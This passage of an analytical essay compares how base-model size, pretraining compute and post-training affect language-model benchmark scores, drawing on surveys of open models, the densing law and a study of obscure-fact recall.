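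The survey also covers many post-training recipes but relatively few ways of pretraining. Only 26 base models have ten or more derivatives in any of the four periods, and Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 633 models. All derivatives of a base model have the same pretraining compute, so a few unusually good or bad base models could shift the curve.

### Where post-training has room to help

Base models already score close to the limit for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. If two models with similar pretraining compute differ by 20 points on IFEval, post-training is a plausible explanation because it often changes IFEval scores by that much. If they differ by 20 points on MMLU-Pro, it makes more sense to examine the base models first.

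This contrast overstates what an ordinary post-training recipe adds, because the limit reflects the best of many derivatives, while each base model gets one score and may lose marks for its answer format. But the limit also moved most over time on MATH and IFEval, as we would expect if developers had been getting better at post-training for those two tests. Better mid-training data could also explain this change.

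Compute predicted the upper limit of scores after post-training more reliably than it predicted the base model's score. Base models trained with more compute quite often scored below those trained with less, but this was much rarer among the best post-trained models. On MuSR, larger base models had no clear advantage, but larger post-trained models did. As in the weight-decay and reasoning-data experiments, the benefit of a better base model may not appear until after post-training.

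Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the limit depends on parameter count and release date:

logit(limit) = time trend + s × log(parameters)

Here logit(p) is log( p / (1 − p) ), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The size effect, s, can differ between early and late models.

| Test | 13B limit, earliest | 13B limit, latest | Size effect, earliest | Size effect, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
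| MATH, hardest level | 3 | 94 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

*Limits in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The paper concludes that small models have nearly reached the top on MATH, while MMLU-Pro still favors large ones. This is right about 13B models, but size still affects math performance. Its effect on MATH has tripled and is now larger than its effect on MMLU-Pro.

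| Test | 3B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 84 | 94 | 98 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35 | 52 | 70 |

*Limits in per cent, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' rounded estimates, assuming natural logarithms.*

On MATH, going from 3B to 13B adds ten points, but going from 13B to 70B adds only four because scores are already close to the maximum. On MMLU-Pro, each of these increases in size adds 17 or 18 points, and the best available post-training hasn't removed the larger models' advantage.

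The 94% may include some memorised answers, since many of the derivatives are built on Qwen2.5 models, which can complete a good number of MATH problems word for word. Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination by checking whether models released after AIME 2025 scored higher on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. They found no clear sign of this among 90 models (p = 0.15). This is reassuring about AIME, but it can't rule out contamination on MATH because every model in the test came out after MATH-500.

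### Why 13B models improved when low-compute models didn't

Zhang and colleagues also report that the limit on MATH has risen at high compute but shows little sign of improvement at low compute. That seems to contradict a rise from 3% to 94% for 13B models, which most people would now call small.

The likely explanation is that newer 13B and 14B models had far more pretraining compute. In the first period, ending in June 2024, the main base model of about this size was Llama 2 13B. By early 2025, Qwen2.5-14B, with 185 derivatives, and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, with 48, had replaced it. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion, half as many as it used for Qwen 3.

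| Base model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 18 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

*Rough estimates, assuming that Alibaba used the same number of tokens at each size.*

Qwen2.5-14B was trained with nearly ten times the compute of Llama 2 13B, which used about as much as Qwen2.5-1.5B. The new 14B replaces the old 13B when we sort models by size, but it belongs with the high-compute models when we sort by compute. The limit on MATH rose among those high-compute models, so the two findings are compatible.

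The 3% estimate and the low-compute comparison also cover different dates. The estimate is for the very start of the data, while the comparison begins with models from October 2024, when people were already post-training Qwen2.5-14B.

Extra compute probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Pooling models from different periods gives a limit of only 54% on these problems at 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the limit on that curve at 1.5 × 10²⁴ would probably still be well below 94%. The rest of the rise must come from differences other than compute, such as better pretraining and mid-training data, better post-training, more training on similar problems, or leaked questions.

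To isolate the contribution of post-training, we would want to see how Llama 2 13B performs with a current post-training recipe. The survey contains little evidence on this, because Llama 2 13B had 15 derivatives in the first period and fewer than ten in each later one. Most people stop post-training an old base model once a better one appears, so even a survey of thousands of models can lack the most useful comparison.

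### Two surveys of 41 models

Two smaller surveys, each of 41 open models, seem to disagree about whether size or instruction tuning matters more.

| | Intent classification | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Model families | 15 | 5 |
| Largest models | 9B | About 32B |
| Task | Write the label that fits a user's request | Complete a sentence about where someone thinks an object is |
| Scoring | The text must match the label | The right word must be more probable than the wrong one |
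| Main result | A 3B instruction-tuned model did better than 7B base models | Only parameter count was a significant predictor |

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* describes instruction tuning as a stronger signal of performance than size among models below 9B. As evidence, it reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct beat every 7B base model tested, though the model only tied with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, at 63.2%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the conclusion depends heavily on which sizes we compare.

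| Qwen2.5 | Base | Instruction-tuned | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.5 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| 3B | 53.8 | 63.2 | 9.4 |
| 7B | 60.0 | 62.5 | 2.5 |

*Average scores in per cent, from the intent-classification survey.*

By the two-by-two method, tuning accounts for about six points of the gap between the 3B base and the 7B instruction-tuned model, and size for about three. Between the 0.5B base and the 3B instruction-tuned model, size accounts for about 35 points and tuning for eight. Tuning can outweigh a modest increase in size, as the survey claims, but the survey's broader claim that tuning generally matters more is wrong. Across all the families with matched pairs, tuning added between 1.2 and 9.5 points.

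The test also suits instruction-tuned models. Each prompt asked for only the label, the model had 20 tokens to answer, and only exact matches counted. A distilled 1.5B reasoning model scored 0.2%, mainly because it ran out of tokens while reasoning, before it gave an answer. A base model that understands the request but continues with other text also gets no credit.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* used a task that doesn't require models to follow instructions. In one of its 192 short passages, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "garage" and "fridge" as the end of a sentence about where David thinks the wine is. This is ordinary text completion, so base models were at no disadvantage. When the researchers gave instruction-tuned models the passages as questions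 in their usual chat format, their average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%.

Each tenfold increase in parameters went with about eight more points of accuracy. For the step from 3B to 7B, this works out at

8 × log₁₀(7/3) ≈ 3 points

So even in the survey where size was the only significant predictor, the small increase in size that the other survey relies on has about the same effect as switching to a suitable prompt. The two surveys disagree much less than their headline findings suggest. One looked mainly at a small difference in size on a task where instruction tuning helps, while the other covered a wide range of sizes on a task where it doesn't.

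The false-belief result also has weaknesses. One of the five families, Pythia, has no instruction-tuned versions, so comparing base and tuned models partly compares families. Models from the same family also tended to respond alike, so the 41 models provide less evidence than 41 unrelated ones would. Tuning had no significant effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B scored highest, at about 74.5%, which suggests that neither tuning nor the largest size was necessary for the best score.

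Neither survey can explain a gap between two instruction-tuned models of the same size, since both models have had post-training. In the intent survey, instruction-tuned 7B models ranged from 52.3% for the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct to 66.0% for the third, a gap of about 14 points between models that share the "instruct" label.

Robustness varied even more among models of the same size. After the researchers added typing errors to the requests in one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, Qwen2-7B-Instruct 11.7 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 25.9. Before the errors, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had been the most accurate of the 41 models on that dataset. The researchers tried only one random set of errors, so the exact losses are uncertain, but parameter count can't explain differences like these.

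### How fast the necessary size falls

If a new 7B model can match an old 70B one, it would be useful to know how quickly that happens. A team led by Sun Maosong at Tsinghua University proposed an answer called the densing law in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. As Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* explains, the team first fitted a curve of performance against size for a set of reference models, then used it to define

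capability density = parameters a reference model needs for the same performance / parameters the model has

A 4B model that performs like a 12B reference model has a density of 3. Across 51 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025. If that trend holds, the size needed for a given level of performance after t months is

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(−t/3.5)

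After a year, the size needed would be about an eleventh of what it was, so a 6.5B model would match a 70B one. Over the whole 26 months, the formula gives a factor of about 170, which would let a 0.4B model match a 70B one. That can't be assumed for every test, because the law describes only the model with the highest density at each point in time, on one combined measure of performance.

The densities in the team's chart are for base models, so the trend can't reflect better post-training in the usual sense, although it may reflect the instruction data that developers now put into mid-training. This is a strong reason to suspect that a performance gap between two models of equal size from different years comes from their base models.

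The law doesn't explain what causes the improvement. In a footnote to their work on a related paper, Sturgeon and Chan point out that density is measured against parameters, not compute, so it would rise if developers just trained small models for longer. This happened when Qwen2.5-14B replaced Llama 2 13B. They also object that the reference models were tiny models the team had trained itself, and that the analysis leaves out some obvious confounders. Practice on test-like tasks is probably one, since it raised newer base models' scores at equal compute.

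### Rare facts still take parameters

The necessary size doesn't seem to be falling for everything. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that models can learn to reason more efficiently but can't compress an arbitrary fact in the same way. Nothing else a model knows will tell it the year in which a small museum opened. If the year could be any of 500, storing it takes

log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits

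Published estimates put a model's storage at roughly two to four bits per parameter, so better training methods can't make such facts free.

Bojie Li tested the densing law directly by comparing 100 open models of different sizes and release dates on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as founding years and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. A tenfold increase in size adds about 15 points on these questions. Under the law, density doubles every 3.5 months, which is equivalent to 0.086 of a tenfold increase in size each month on a log scale (log₁₀ 2 divided by 3.5). Scores at fixed size should therefore rise by about 1.3 points a month. The observed gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

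The same paper ran this analysis on developers' published scores for some familiar tests.

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |

*Gains in points, from Bojie Li.*

At a fixed size, GPQA scores rose by about 24 points a year, while SimpleQA scores hardly changed. Most of these are finished models, and their developers chose the test settings, so the gains combine better pretraining, better post-training and more practice. The SimpleQA result also comes from only ten models. But the order of the tests makes sense, because scores at a fixed size rose faster on tests that depend more on reasoning.

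The paper's results call for some caution. Bojie Li has said that AI agents generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Sturgeon and Chan (2026) found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored small models more generously than the paper described. When they corrected these problems, the estimated size of the leading closed models fell from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion, but they don't trust the new figure either.

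The flat trend over time held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis with adjustments for developer and model family, and with both scoring methods. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time. They conclude that recall of obscure facts hasn't improved at fixed size, but that this doesn't refute the densing law in general, because it was never meant to cover such facts. The result also fits the almost identical PopQA scores of the two Llama 3.1 70B recipes.

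8B models can still differ in what they know. At two bits per parameter, an 8B model could in principle store well over a billion founding years, so lack of space can't be the only reason it doesn't know most of them. How often the training text mentions a fact also matters. On 78 of the questions, the share of models that knew the answer correlated at 0.77 with how often people viewed the relevant English Wikipedia page. Li treats page views as a rough guide to how much people write about a subject. A developer that trains on more text about Chinese medicine, for example, could produce a small model that knows more about it than a competitor's larger model.

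Refusals can also distort a factual score, as they did in the Olmo biographies. In heavily safety-tuned models, refusals on questions the model would otherwise get right can lower the score by tens of points. When two models of the same size differ widely on obscure facts, counting the refusals helps show whether the gap reflects a difference in knowledge.
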